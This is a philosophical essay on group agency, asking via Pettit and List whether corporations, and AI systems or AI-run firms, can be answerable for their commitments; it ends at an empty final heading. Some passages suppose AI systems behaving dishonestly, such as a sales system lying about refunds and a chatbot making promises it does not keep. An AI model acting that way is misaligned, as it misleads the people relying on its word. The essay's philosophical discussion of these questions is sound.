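# Group agency and artificial agents: can AI systems, or firms run by them, be answerable for their commitments?

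## What makes a corporation answerable for its word?

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collective, such as a company, a church or a state, to act as an agent distinct from its members. Lawyers and theologians argued about it in the thirteenth century and philosophers still do, largely because the answer affects who can be held responsible. If a company is an agent, the company itself may be to blame when it sells contaminated food, even if no single employee did anything very bad, and the company itself is answerable for its promises. If it is only a group of people linked by contracts, then "the company gave its word" is a loose way of talking about particular people.

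People have started to ask the same question about AI systems, and about businesses in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions and deal with outsiders. Corporations are the obvious place to begin because they are artificial agents that people already hold to their word, and there is a fairly detailed theory of why that makes sense.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Philip Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible for their actions because they are conversable agents, and all conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do. He calls an agent conversable if it responds to reasons and uses words to commit itself to attitudes and actions, so that others can rely on it and hold it to what it said. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it has the capacities that make praise or blame appropriate. Answerability, the everyday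 notion behind both conversability and fitness to be held responsible, means being open to a proper demand for reasons, correction or redress.

Very little of this depends on company law. Corporations have some distinctive legal features. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their capital (asset lock-in), they do not owe the company's debts (limited liability), and a bankrupt shareholder's creditors cannot take the company's assets (entity shielding). These features explain why people speak of a corporation as separate from the people in it. A club's actions are those of its members, but a corporation has directors, shareholders and employees, and none of these groups is the corporation. Pettit nonetheless sets the legal features aside. He thinks the argument works equally well for universities, political parties and states.

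### The bottle robot, the firm and the market

The claim that a corporation is an agent needs a definition of "agent". Pettit uses an example from *Group Agency* (2011), the book he wrote with the philosopher Christian List. A small robot with eyes on stalks, wheels and arms stands on a table among several bottles. If a bottle is lying on its side, the robot drives to it and sets it upright; otherwise it does nothing. It makes mistakes only in awkward conditions: when the lights are off, when there is a photograph of a fallen bottle, or when a bottle lies so near the edge of the table that the robot knocks it to the floor.

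Most people would be happy to call this thing an agent, and the reasons they would give are the conditions of agency. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, states them in general form:

- Representation: the entity has states that encode how things are.
- Motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be.
- Action: it takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of its goals, in line with its representations.

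List and Pettit treat the conditions for agency as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) points out in its summary of their book, so an agent doesn't also need a brain, a body or an inner life. The conditions are deliberately easy to meet. List counts even a thermostat as an agent, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature and switches the heating to close the gap, though he says agents range from the very basic to the extremely complex. The robot can also make mistakes and still be an agent, because its agency depends on how reliably it forms its representations and acts on them when nobody has rigged the situation.

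A firm meets the same conditions as the robot. It has purposes, some more important than others, forms judgements about its opportunities, and acts on those judgements more or less reliably. A firm runs on people adjusting to one another and the robot runs on circuits, but the conditions are about function. It matters that there is a fact about how the firm would respond to news it has not yet had. If a major supplier went bankrupt tomorrow, somebody in the firm would notice, somebody would have the job of choosing a replacement, and others would place their orders accordingly. Pettit calls this pattern of updating a kinematics. It rests on what the philosopher Peter French called the corporation's decision-making structure.

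People who deny that firms are agents usually compare them to markets. When commentators say that "the market thinks bank shares are overvalued", nobody takes them literally. The objection is that a firm, like a market, is a web of contracts, so talk of what a firm thinks is equally figurative. Pettit replies that this inference is invalid, because two things can have the same ingredients but be organised differently. Trees and animals are both made of cells, but the fact that trees are not agents doesn't show that animals aren't.

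That answers the objection as stated, but the positive case has to come from the decision-making structure. A market has no procedure for settling on a goal, reviewing its options and having somebody carry out the decision, even though it responds to information, sometimes faster than firms do. List draws the line in much the same place. A crowd of pedestrians who happen to converge in a stampede is too unstructured to be an agent, and so perhaps is "the industrial working class", the philosopher Anthony Quinton's example when he argued that group attitudes are only ever a metaphor for members' attitudes.

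List also argues that group agency is real, not just a useful fiction. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with beliefs and aims, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If social science cannot do without that assumption, we have some reason to believe it, just as we believe in physical forces because physics cannot do without them. He claims only provisional support for this conclusion, which seems right, since a better social science might not need the assumption.

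### Saying what one thinks

So far the corporation is on a par with the robot, which nobody holds to its word because it doesn't give its word. An observer can interpret a robot or a dog as having desires and beliefs, but neither can offer an interpretation of itself. A corporation does this through authorised spokespersons, who are people or committees whose words count as the organisation's own under its rules. They explain its goals, defend its view of the market, and tell a supplier, a bank or the tax office what it is going to do.

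Pettit's argument about corporations starts from how individuals talk about their own minds. Suppose a friend asks whether you believe the last train has gone. You look at the clock and the timetable rather than searching your recent behaviour for clues about your psychology. You answer the question about your belief by answering the question about the train. Similarly, if someone asks whether you intend to come on Friday, you consider whether to come. In both cases, speaking is part of making up your mind. Pettit borrows an old phrase and says that people have a maker's knowledge of their own attitudes, whereas an onlooker would have only a reporter's knowledge of them.

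Reporting, avowing and promising differ in the excuses they leave a speaker whose actions don't match her words. Someone who merely *reports* an attitude can say that she has since changed her mind, or that she misread herself at the time, as she might have misread anybody else. Someone who *avows* the attitude can't say that she misread herself. If she said "I'll be there", she was deciding, so it makes no sense for her to explain her absence by saying that she was wrong about what she had decided. She can still say that she changed her mind, but someone who *promises* can't use that excuse either.

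| What the speaker does | "I was mistaken about my own mind" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an intention | open | open |
| Avows it | closed | open |
| Promises to act | closed | closed |

Listeners tend to give ordinary statements the stronger readings. They normally take "I believe that p" as an avowal, and often take "I'll be there" as a promise. A speaker who wants to commit to less has to say so explicitly, for example with "I seem to be inclined to come, but I may be misjudging myself" or "I mean to come, but I could still change my mind."

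A speaker can make herself easier to believe by giving up excuses in advance. If she cannot say "I misjudged myself" or "I changed my mind", she stands to lose her reputation when she fails to do what she said, so her listener has a reason to count on her. In an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Pettit compares this to staking money on a claim. If I tell you that the animal in the distance is a zebra and you doubt me, I can offer to pay you if I am wrong.

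Giving up excuses makes a speaker's words credible only if the speaker would really lose something by failing to keep them. That depends on the speaker's situation, whatever words they use. A con man who will be in another town tomorrow can promise as fluently as anyone, but the excuses he gives up were worth nothing to him. Pettit sets deception aside "for the sake of simplicity", which is reasonable in an account of what commitment is, though he grants that deception matters for people and for corporations.

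### The loan

Pettit's main example of a corporate commitment is a debt. The appropriate officers of a company sign a loan that the company is to repay on a fixed schedule at a fixed rate of interest. Some disaffected shareholders then object that the company never intended this, that the officers were wrong about its intentions, and that it therefore owes nothing.

This complaint has no standing in law or custom. The officers acted within the company's rules, and by signing they formed the company's intention and made its promise, much as a person does by saying "I'll be there." The company had no earlier state of mind for them to misdescribe. The complaint would make sense if their job had been to survey the members' opinions and report the result, because a shareholder who found an error could then ask for a correction.

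According to Pettit, spokespersons get this power from the other members. By accepting the rules, openly or tacitly, the members commit themselves to backing what the spokespersons say and acting accordingly. For example, the accounts department pays a loan instalment when it falls due. Members have a good motive to bind themselves in this way, the same one an individual has. No bank would lend to a body whose members felt free to disown its signature, so without spokespersons whose words bind them, the members would lose most of the benefits of incorporating.

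A corporation is answerable for its word only if it has a rule that determines whose words count as its own and people who are disposed to act on them. The officer who signs doesn't have to agree privately with what she signs. She may think a loan is a terrible idea, but the company has still made the promise. If a company had perfect rules about who may sign but its staff ignored whatever was signed, it would have a spokesperson but could not make commitments.

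An older worry is that a corporation only borrows its mind. Thomas Hobbes thought every corporate body borrows it from either a single ruler or a committee that votes by majority. Pettit agrees that an organisation with one dictatorial spokesperson expresses that person's mind and has none of its own. But he denies that other organisations merely borrow theirs, because majority votes on connected questions can produce contradictory views, and a body that contradicts itself is no use to anyone who wants to do business with it. Its members therefore have to check the results and resolve any contradictions, and the view they settle on may be one that no mechanical count of their opinions would have produced.

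Hobbes came late to the subject. In a document of 1246 addressed to the University of Paris, Pope Innocent IV described such a body as a *persona ficta*, and readers have disagreed ever since about what *ficta* means. Theologians generally took the phrase to mean a pretend person, while lawyers and political thinkers, who had more influence in the long run, took it to mean an artificial person, real but made by humans. Innocent was concerned that the university had no soul, so nobody could excommunicate it and send it to hell. The lawyers replied that it could still answer for itself in court and suffer more mundane penalties. Pettit sides with the lawyers, provided that "person" is understood functionally, as an agent that can speak for itself and commit itself, with no implication about moral status.

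### Why blame is different from dog training

All of that supports the premise that corporations are conversable. The other premise, that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, depends on what holding someone responsible means. It must involve more than identifying a cause, because a hurricane causes damage and nobody holds it responsible. It might mean using penalties and rewards to shape behavior, as an owner does by scolding a dog for wetting the carpet and patting it for asking to go out. Perhaps blame among adults is a more polite way of doing this.

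Pettit objects that conditioning tends to stop working on people once they see it for what it is. He mentions a cartoon in which a boss leans over his desk and tells a cowering employee that he hears the man responds well to intimidation. The joke is that saying this aloud spoils the intimidation. Blame can work openly. When I hold you to your promise, I can be entirely open about what I am doing, and usually I am. In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit builds an account of respect on this contrast between giving people reasons to believe or intend something and getting that result by whatever means work.

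On this account, to hold someone responsible is to treat her earlier words as real avowals and promises and to expect her to live up to them. If she does, others go on relying on her. If she does not, they may doubt that she ever had the capacity to understand and honour what she was saying. Far more often, they assume that she had the capacity and failed to use it, and they rebuke her. In the Carroll interview, Pettit describes how the rebuke grows out of encouragement. A friend who said "you can do it" beforehand says "you could have done it" after the failure. Blame of this kind is a way of not giving up on someone. People are also held to unspoken commitments. Everybody knows that everybody expects them not to lie or use violence, and a person who does nothing to cancel that expectation is answerable as if she had promised.

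Pettit gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible for a particular act, and names them after the conditions for serious sin in the traditional catechism:

- Grave matter: the agent had a choice that was not trivial.
- Full knowledge of the guilt: the agent was in a position to know the common expectations and to judge the options in the light of them.
- Full consent of the will: the agent was able to choose as that judgement required, and to do so because the judgement required it.

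List divides the conditions slightly differently, into moral agency (the capacity to make normative judgements and be guided by them), relevant information and free choice. This division is useful in practice because it separates an agent's ability to judge from the information it had, and an agent often lacks one but not the other.

An agent can fail to meet the conditions in two ways. If it lacks the general capacity to make or keep commitments, as a dog or an infant does, it is *exempt*. If it has the capacity but something prevents it from using it on a particular occasion, it has an *excuse*, such as a broken leg, a serious threat, or ignorance of something it had no chance to notice. The excuse fails if the agent was to blame for the obstacle. The distinction matters when deciding whom to deal with, because someone with an excuse this week is still worth trusting next week, while an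 exempt agent's promise was never worth taking.

Free will raises a challenge here. A person may have the capacity, have no excuse, and still fail. If her capacity is just a natural disposition to respond to reasons, her failure presumably came from some glitch in her brain, and it seems harsh to blame her for that. Pettit, who worked out this reply with the philosopher Victoria McGeer, says that blame serves to regulate behavior. Expecting things of people, with a penalty if they fail, makes them more likely to comply. Threats and broken legs count as excuses because blame can do no good in those cases. If every glitch counted too, nobody could ever be blamed. This reply will not satisfy readers who think people must deserve blame in some deeper sense, but their objection applies to blaming human beings as much as corporations.

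### Could a company plead incapacity?

The conclusion now follows, unless a corporation can claim to be a limited conversable agent, one that talks and signs contracts but cannot make moral judgements. Pettit argues that such a claim would refute itself. To announce that it cannot judge whether selling toxic food is wrong, a company must have the concept of wrong, and in his view having the concept brings the ability to make the judgement.

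This argument usefully shows that no agent can be conversable and also plead moral incompetence. But it depends on the premise about conversability more than it seems to, because it works only if the company's statement is a real assertion made with understanding, which is what that premise was meant to establish. Someone unsure whether the company is conversable could still reply that it had merely issued some words.

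He gives a more practical answer to a second plea, in which the company admits that it knows right from wrong but says it lacks the means to police its own staff. That may be true today, but most companies have the resources to set up a system of discipline, and an agent that can give itself a capacity cannot keep using the lack of it as an excuse. Shortage of time may excuse the first or second failure, but not later ones.

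In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. Pettit has used this case, and List retells it, to show why it matters whether a company can be held responsible. The inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level. Yet the courts held nobody responsible on a scale that matched the disaster, because the law required an individual culprit and the sloppiness was spread across the whole company. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone would normally be responsible for the harm but no suitable bearer of the responsibility can be found. Pettit thinks that unless we blame the company itself in such cases, people will be able to incorporate for harmful purposes and get away with it. He also holds that an employee who was negligent in her role can be to blame alongside the company.

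List holds that a company must itself meet the conditions for being a responsible agent. The badness of a responsibility gap in a case like the ferry does not show that the company meets them, because perhaps nobody is answerable for some harms. List suggests that lawmakers could ensure that companies meet the conditions by refusing a charter or licence to any powerful organisation that cannot show it has procedures for making normative judgements and acting on them.

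Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, doubts that firms the size of Amazon or Volkswagen meet the conditions, or can do wrong at all. He allows that group moral agents may exist, but thinks the arguments of Pettit, French and others support, at best, the moral agency of comparatively small groups inside the corporation. He concludes that corporations should not be prosecuted.

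The complaint has some force in the case of the loan, since a handful of officers negotiated it and most of the staff never heard about it. But the company would still owe the money if all those officers retired. Their agreement could not have that effect unless everyone else treated their signatures as binding, and Pettit builds his account on this fact. The account seems stronger for promises than for guilt. We can say that a company owes a debt if there are rules and people who follow them. It is much harder to say that a firm with hundreds of thousands of employees judged something to be wrong and did it anyway, because we have to find where the firm as a whole made that judgement.

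Another approach puts less weight on the company's private moral reasoning and starts from relationships and communication. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm develop it in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Their central requirement is that a corporation can recognise the authority that other moral agents have in relation to it. In the case of the loan, the company would have to understand that the bank is entitled to demand payment, not just foresee that the bank will make trouble. This fits Pettit's picture of blame as something that passes openly between two parties.

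### Does judgement need conversation?

Pettit has since extended the idea from corporations to the human mind in general. *When Minds Converse* (Pettit 2025) argues that human minds are special because humans can speak, reversing the usual explanation. The book, which grew out of his 2019 Locke lectures at Oxford, is a long thought experiment about creatures much like us who acquire a simple language. It traces six capacities to their conversations: judgement, reasoning, a reflective kind of perception, commitment to norms and values, holding one another responsible, and relating to one another as persons. In each case a social skill comes first, and the private mental skill is a copy of it. The creatures start asking themselves questions once they have learned to answer other people's, and they start making resolutions, and reproaching themselves for breaking them, once they have learned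 to make promises to others.

O'Madagain's (2026) review, *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, explains how the argument applies to judgement. Two hunters need to work together, but one says the deer are in the valley and the other says they are on the mountain. They cannot hunt until they settle the disagreement, and to settle it each has to produce evidence, so each comes under pressure to keep track of the evidence. Conversation builds this capacity indirectly, by making life hard for anyone who lacks it, as a colder climate favours animals with thicker fur.

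O'Madagain and his colleagues have tested something close to this. They showed children two pieces of evidence about where a marble was hidden, and in some trials the second contradicted the first. Three-year-olds mostly went with whatever they had seen last and didn't check again. When they instead saw one piece of evidence and then watched a partner choose the opposite place, they were significantly more likely to look again before deciding. Pettit would predict that disagreement with another person prompts more checking than a contradiction in the child's own evidence.

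The researchers then ran the experiment with great apes and got the reverse result. Apes who had seen conflicting evidence went back for another look more reliably than the three-year-olds did, and they largely ignored a partner who chose differently. So at least one species weighs evidence without having talked about it. O'Madagain concludes that there are several routes to judgement. A hunting animal that double-checks where its prey has gone will eat more often than one that doesn't, and it doesn't need conversation to do this. He leaves open how far such wordless capacities go.

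This is a good objection to the claim, which O'Madagain finds in several places in the book, that judgement needs conversation. It is a much weaker objection to the account of commitment, because an ape that looks twice has weighed its evidence but has told nobody what to expect, so nobody can hold it to anything. People and animals form many of their beliefs without noticing, but corporations seem unable to form attitudes without words. Pettit remarks in a footnote to his earlier essay that a corporation forms an attitude only when its members subscribe to some form of words.

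## Does the argument carry over from corporations to AI systems?

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) makes the fullest case for extending the theory to machines. List is a functionalist about agency. He thinks a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the role it plays, regardless of what the system is made of. His argument has five steps.

1. Anything that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on both is an agent, and different kinds of "hardware" can support this. The hardware is biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in companies and states.
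2. A group agent is therefore already a kind of artificial intelligence, which runs on people following procedures where a robot runs on circuits.
3. Agency isn't enough for responsibility. A responsible agent needs some further capacities, but these are functional too.
4. Some companies have those capacities.
5. So being artificial is no bar to having them, and an AI system that had them would also be fit to be held responsible.

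This argument is about what is possible. It removes one objection, that only human beings could ever qualify, but it doesn't show that any particular machine does.

List says that others saw the parallel before him. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum drew it in a 1992 article on legal personhood for AI, which pointed out that corporations are liable under criminal law although they aren't human. Migle Laukyte developed the parallel philosophically from 2014 onwards. Laukyte's *Artificial agents among us* (2017) goes through List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility and argues that a machine could, in principle, meet each condition that a group can meet.

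### What a machine would have to be able to do

List sets the same three conditions for AI systems as for companies: moral agency (the capacity to make moral judgements and respond to them), knowledge of the relevant facts or reasonable access to them, and control over the choice.

An animal lacks moral agency, however clever it is. A person whose captors feed her false information may lack the knowledge needed to be answerable, and a person with a compulsion may lack the control. A company can go some way towards moral agency by having an ethics committee or a compliance department, if the rest of the business acts on their decisions.

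Laukyte thinks moral judgement is the hardest of these for a machine. Her example is a military robot that comes across a child soldier who is about to shoot at civilians. The robot's choice matters morally whether or not it uses moral reasoning to choose. But to be responsible, the robot would have to understand what is at stake, and she accepts that the machines of her time did not reason in this way. She replies that machines might acquire the ability later, perhaps by learning from what people do. She adds that we may already be able to interpret a machine's conduct as if it came from moral reasoning, without asking what goes on inside. She takes this idea of interpretation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict what it does.

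The second reply seems too easy. On Pettit's account, a responsible agent must be able to do the right thing *because* it judges it to be right. A robot that copies decent people could behave well for years without ever making such a judgement, and Laukyte grants that it might not understand what is right about the conduct it copies. List is more careful here than Laukyte. He treats our ability to interpret something as an agent as good evidence that it is one, but what makes it an agent is having the relevant states and acting on them, so the evidence can mislead. We can't tell from the robot's good conduct in familiar situations whether it has a judgement that would guide it in an unfamiliar one.

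List describes two ways of trying to build such a judgement into a machine. Suppose a driverless car must either hit a child or swerve and break the mirror of a parked vehicle. Nobody could anticipate every such situation, so the car must be able to assess them itself. Programmers could write moral rules into it, which would make its compliance easier to check beforehand, but moral philosophers have found it extremely difficult to reduce morality to rules. Alternatively, programmers could train the car on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. That might come closer to human judgement but would be harder to verify.

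List writes, "I am not claiming that truly conversable AI systems already exist." His examples in 2021 were mostly vehicles, drones and medical systems, none of which could defend a decision in conversation. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can produce moral reasons on request, which gets them past the most obvious obstacle. But List's condition also requires the system's judgement to affect what it does, and a system can produce reasons without meeting that requirement.

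### People are part of a company but not of a machine

List concedes that people constitute a company, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and run, by designing it and putting it into operation. Everything that a company's members think and do together determines what the company thinks and does. (Philosophers say that the company's attitudes supervene on those of its members.) Sceptics therefore suspect that a company's attitudes are just its members' attitudes. List and Pettit answered them with formal results showing that a group's view on a question need not be any function, such as the majority, of its members' views on that same question.

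The suspicion doesn't arise in this form with an AI system, because its developers could think and do exactly the same things tomorrow as today, and the system could still do something new. List compares developers to parents, who play a large part in shaping a child but don't normally answer for what she does as an adult. Developers, owners and operators can still be responsible for what a system does, but only because of a role they played, such as designing it, authorising its use or knowingly operating it.

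This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any responsibility we attribute to an AI system must really belong to humans. If anything, the machine is more clearly a separate agent than the company is. But a separate agent isn't necessarily a responsible one, and a company's claim to responsibility may depend more on the people inside it than List allows.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, review the usual moral reasons for and against blaming companies and find that most of them depend on the company's having human members. For example, punishing a company may lead its shareholders to watch the managers more closely, but it may also hurt the cleaners, who had nothing to do with the offence. Neither consideration applies to a program, because its parts can't learn a lesson or suffer an injustice.

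They illustrate the difference with a system that approves mortgages. A racist programmer writes it, and it makes racist decisions. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system keeps making racist decisions. By contrast, if all the members of a racist group gave up theirs, the group would change, because they would start to remove its racist policies.

The contrast is not as sharp as they make it. A bank could go on using a discriminatory scoring formula long after the last prejudiced employee had left, because nobody had looked at it. But the bank's employees might still look at the formula and be ashamed of it, whereas the lending system has no people inside it. Unless the system can examine its own decisions, someone outside has to correct them.

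Bhargava and Velasquez also think that companies have an excuse for nearly everything they do, because a company can act only through its members and so has to do what they make it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired. This argument gets the relation between a company and its officers wrong. When a company's board approves a loan under the company's rules, the approval is the company's own decision, not outside interference with it. Laukyte reports a similar point from List and Pettit, that my neurons move my arm without taking away my control over it.

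Laukyte tries to extend the same comparison to machines, arguing that designers no more deprive a machine of control than neurons deprive a person of it. But neurons are part of the person, whereas designers are separate from the machine and much more like the neuroscientist. So an objection that fails against companies may have some force against AI systems.

Bhargava and Velasquez add that a bad intention alone does not make a company guilty of a bad result. In their example, a mafia boss plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots and kills the rival. The boss wanted his rival dead but did not murder him. Likewise, a theory that attributes beliefs and intentions to companies still has to explain how a company's intention produced the harm through employees who may not have been to blame.

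This is a real gap for harms, but it matters less for promises. When an authorised officer signs a loan, the rules make her signature the company's act, so there is no hidden chain of causes to trace. The mafia case therefore gives us reason to be more confident about corporate debts than about corporate guilt.

They leave open whether AI systems can ever be responsible and recommend arguing about AI directly. List's argument can still hold if we follow this advice, because his conditions don't mention companies or human beings. He needs companies only to show that something other than an individual human can meet the conditions. Without that proof, he could still say that the conditions don't rule out machines, but he would have no example of an artificial agent that meets them.

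### Is a company's conversability borrowed?

Suppose a bank writes to a company to ask why an instalment is late. An employee in the finance department reads the letter, understands that the company owes the bank both the money and an explanation, and replies. One could say that the company is conversable only because she is. If so, companies are a poor model for AI systems, which have no human members to give them that ability.

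List answers this worry, which a referee raised, in two footnotes. He doesn't deny that a company's ability to respond to reasons may come from its members. He says the company's moral agency depends on the company itself having that ability, however the organisation produces it. Conversability, like agency itself, is "multiply realizable", meaning that different mechanisms can produce it, and an AI system would need a different one from a company's.

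So the objection doesn't prove that machines are incapable. Every conversable thing so far has had people in it, but it doesn't follow that every conversable thing must. But the reply also reduces what we can learn from companies. A translation agency with Finnish-speaking staff can translate Finnish, and it isn't a human being, yet we can't learn from its success whether a machine could do the job without a Finnish speaker.

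List and Pettit explain a group's capacity for moral judgement by saying that its members can judge moral questions and put them on the group's agenda. Laukyte accepts that this explanation isn't available for an artificial agent, and suggests instead that machines may develop the ability in some other way. In a separate discussion of structure, she argues that a group agent is a single entity and not the sum of its members, so the lack of members shouldn't disqualify a machine. That is true of agency, but it doesn't explain how a machine would become capable of moral judgement.

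A harder case would be a firm whose employees are all competent but blind to moral reasons. They follow an excellent manual that tells them which complaints to pass on, what to weigh, and when to apologise and pay. If the firm is conversable, then the ability belongs to the organisation, and List's reply is strong enough. If it only appears to be, then the understanding in ordinary firms belongs to their employees. I doubt that most people have a settled intuition about which is right. A lot would depend on what the firm did with a complaint that the manual did not cover.

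### Does blame need somebody who can feel it?

Some philosophers of group agency add a fourth condition to List's three, that a blameworthy agent must be able to feel that it has done wrong. They argue that a sophisticated machine might meet the first three and it would still make no sense to blame it, because it could not suffer from the blame, feel remorse or earn forgiveness. Companies can meet the fourth condition because their members do the feeling. When a ferry company's safety director reads the report on a sinking and thinks "we did wrong", in her role and from the company's point of view, her awareness counts as the company's. If this is correct, today's machines do not meet the fourth condition, although companies do.

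List thinks an entity can be responsible without being conscious, because responsibility requires only the capacities for judgement, knowledge and control, which an observer can study from outside. In his view, an entity does need at least the potential for subjective experience to matter for its own sake, and to have rights that don't rest on its usefulness to others. He also thinks neither companies nor the AI systems of 2021 were conscious, because neither had the densely integrated processing and feedback that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness in the mammalian brain. He offers this as an empirical claim that could be false.

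Erskine (2024) takes a similar position in *AI and the future of IR*, which discusses world politics. She distinguishes between flesh-and-blood moral agents, institutional ones such as states and companies, and synthetic ones, machines that could bear duties but do not yet exist. Institutions aren't sentient, but she counts them as moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on their conduct and act. Their members are sentient, however, so sanctions against a guilty state can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A guilty machine has no members to hurt, though dismantling it might harm someone who relied on it, such as an elderly person in its care.

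Studying ordinary companies can't settle this dispute, because they all have both the procedures that List and Erskine emphasise and members who can feel guilty. A business with no people in it could have the procedures without the members. Suppose a company replaces its officers with software one at a time, while its letters, apologies and payments stay the same. On the view that blame requires feeling, the company stops being blameworthy when the last person who could feel guilty on its behalf leaves. On List's view, nothing important has changed, as long as the software can do what the officers did.

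The case for requiring a responsible agent to have feelings is strongest for punishment. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that we cannot hold an autonomous weapon responsible because we cannot punish it. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to hold a driverless car responsible for killing someone, since infecting it with a virus seems as pointless as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They say that when a court punishes a company, at least somebody feels it, usually the shareholders. But the shareholders often had no part in the offence, so their pain is an odd basis for the company's guilt.

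Feeling seems less important for commitments. If a company misses an instalment, the bank wants an explanation, the money and some assurance about the next instalment. It doesn't usually care whether anyone in the finance department feels bad. A machine that could provide those things would have answered the bank's demand, even if calling it guilty made no sense. But the possibility of losing something must still influence what the machine does. Otherwise, the bank has no more reason to rely on its promise than on a con man's. Shame and fear help make people respond to possible losses, and a machine would need something else that made it respond to them.

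### Does it matter where a machine's values came from?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that a machine could have every capacity List names and still not be responsible. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2016) builds on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. Suppose one person became generous over many years, in which she had chances to question her values and keep or drop them, while another became equally generous overnight because a neuroscientist altered her brain. They may now think and act in the same way, but on a view like Mele's the second isn't autonomous in her generosity, because the neuroscientist bypassed her control over her values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in the second person's position because engineers made them.

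Hakli and Mäkelä don't think companies are responsible either. They call it the standard view that adult humans are responsible for their actions while animals, robots and collectives are not. They return to robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which also considers groups made up of people and machines. List reads that paper as an argument against the responsibility of both robots and collectives. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore accept much of the parallel between companies and machines but draw the opposite conclusion, that neither is responsible.

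List's comparison with parents is one possible answer. Nobody chooses her genes or upbringing, and if that were enough to remove responsibility, no human would have any. A defender of Mele's view can reply that a child argues with her parents and gradually takes over forming her own character. Laukyte thinks machines can do something similar. Designers give a machine its initial autonomy, but a machine that learns from experience can extend it, so she calls its autonomy "self-reinforcing".

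Whether that is enough probably depends on how far the designers determined what the system did. If a developer deliberately builds a sales system to lie about refunds, it is natural to blame the developer, just as we blame the neuroscientist for what his victim does. If the developer tried to make the system honest and it lies anyway, nobody gave it dishonest values on purpose, so the manipulation story fits less well. This doesn't show that the system is responsible, because a brake can also fail without anyone intending it to, and we don't hold the brake responsible.

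Similarly, a contract that someone signs under hypnosis doesn't bind her. But a woman whose parents raised her strictly to keep her word still owes what she promises, and a lender might consider her a better risk because of her upbringing. So being shaped by others doesn't by itself cancel a person's commitment, but it is cancelled if somebody else settled that particular commitment and left her no chance to consider it.

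Erskine argues that current machines lack "reflexive autonomy", the capacity to evaluate and revise the code that guides them and to act on reasons of their own. Engineers call the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, autonomous because it can find, track and destroy a target without further human help. But it can't evaluate whether it should fire. Until machines can reflect on their plans and preferences and change them independently, she says, those plans and preferences belong to the people who built and operate the machines.

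If Erskine means that a machine must be able to rewrite its own code, the test is too hard, because people can't rewrite their neurons. She stresses that people count as moral agents even though they are inconsistent, incompletely informed and only partly rational. A fairer test would be whether the system can reconsider a goal when given a good reason, and then act on the new goal when the situation comes up again. A company passes this test when it admits that a refund policy is unfair, changes the policy and trains its staff to follow the new one. A machine could pass without rewriting its code, but it would have to change its later behavior, not just agree with its critic.

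### A machine that says it cannot make moral judgements

Chatbots sometimes answer moral questions by saying that they are only AIs and cannot make moral judgements. Pettit argues that when a company makes this kind of plea, the plea is self-refuting, because the company needs the concept of wrong to make it, and anything that has that concept is able to make moral judgements. Does the same argument apply to a chatbot?

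The argument carries over to a chatbot only if the chatbot is asserting something it understands. A vending machine might have a sign that reads "This machine cannot make moral judgements." The sign is true, and it doesn't refute itself, because the owner is making the assertion, not the machine. If the chatbot's sentence is like the sign, it doesn't contradict itself, and it isn't a plea either.

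We rarely doubt that a company understands what it says about right and wrong, because a human being who knows what "wrong" means writes its statements, and the company's rules make her words count as the company's. Whether a chatbot understands such words is in dispute, so an argument that assumes it does can't settle the matter. Developers can also train a model to claim or deny that it has moral judgement without much changing how it handles moral questions, so its statements about its own capacities are weak evidence either way.

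Better evidence would come from how the system uses the word "wrong". One could describe a company that sells contaminated baby food, then change the facts so that the company didn't know, or it knew but the label carried a warning, or a recall would have left a town with no food. A system that changes its verdict when a relevant fact changes, keeps it when an irrelevant one does, and explains the difference shows much of the ability it says it lacks. Its answers would then be evidence against the disclaimer, independent of Pettit's contradiction.

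Having a concept also doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. A colour-blind man can say truthfully, and without contradicting himself, that he can't tell red from green. He understands the words well enough to say so because he can rely on other people to tell him which things are red. A language model learned the word "wrong" from human writing, so perhaps it relies on us in much the same way. Pettit could answer that moral judgement, unlike colour vision, doesn't depend on a special sense that a speaker might lack, and that knowing what "wrong" means is largely a matter of knowing which considerations count against an action. This is plausible, but we would still need to test whether the model can recognise those considerations in new cases.

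Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only half of what responsibility requires. Pettit (2016), in *Corporate Realities and Democratic Ideals*, requires an agent to be able to act on its moral judgements as well as make them. An agent can say "I know this is wrong, but I can't reliably stop myself" without contradiction. If a company says this, Pettit's reply is again that it could set up a system of discipline.

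That reply does not carry over easily to AI systems. A company can hire a compliance officer, rewrite its procedures and dismiss the people who ignore them. A chatbot that tends to make promises it will not keep usually has no comparable power over itself. It can't decide to retrain itself, and it may have no say in its safeguards. Its developer has that power, and so, to a lesser extent, does the business that deploys it. "I could not help it" may therefore be a good excuse for the chatbot, but it does not excuse the people who could have fixed the problem.

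## Does a chatbot that says "I promise" promise anything?

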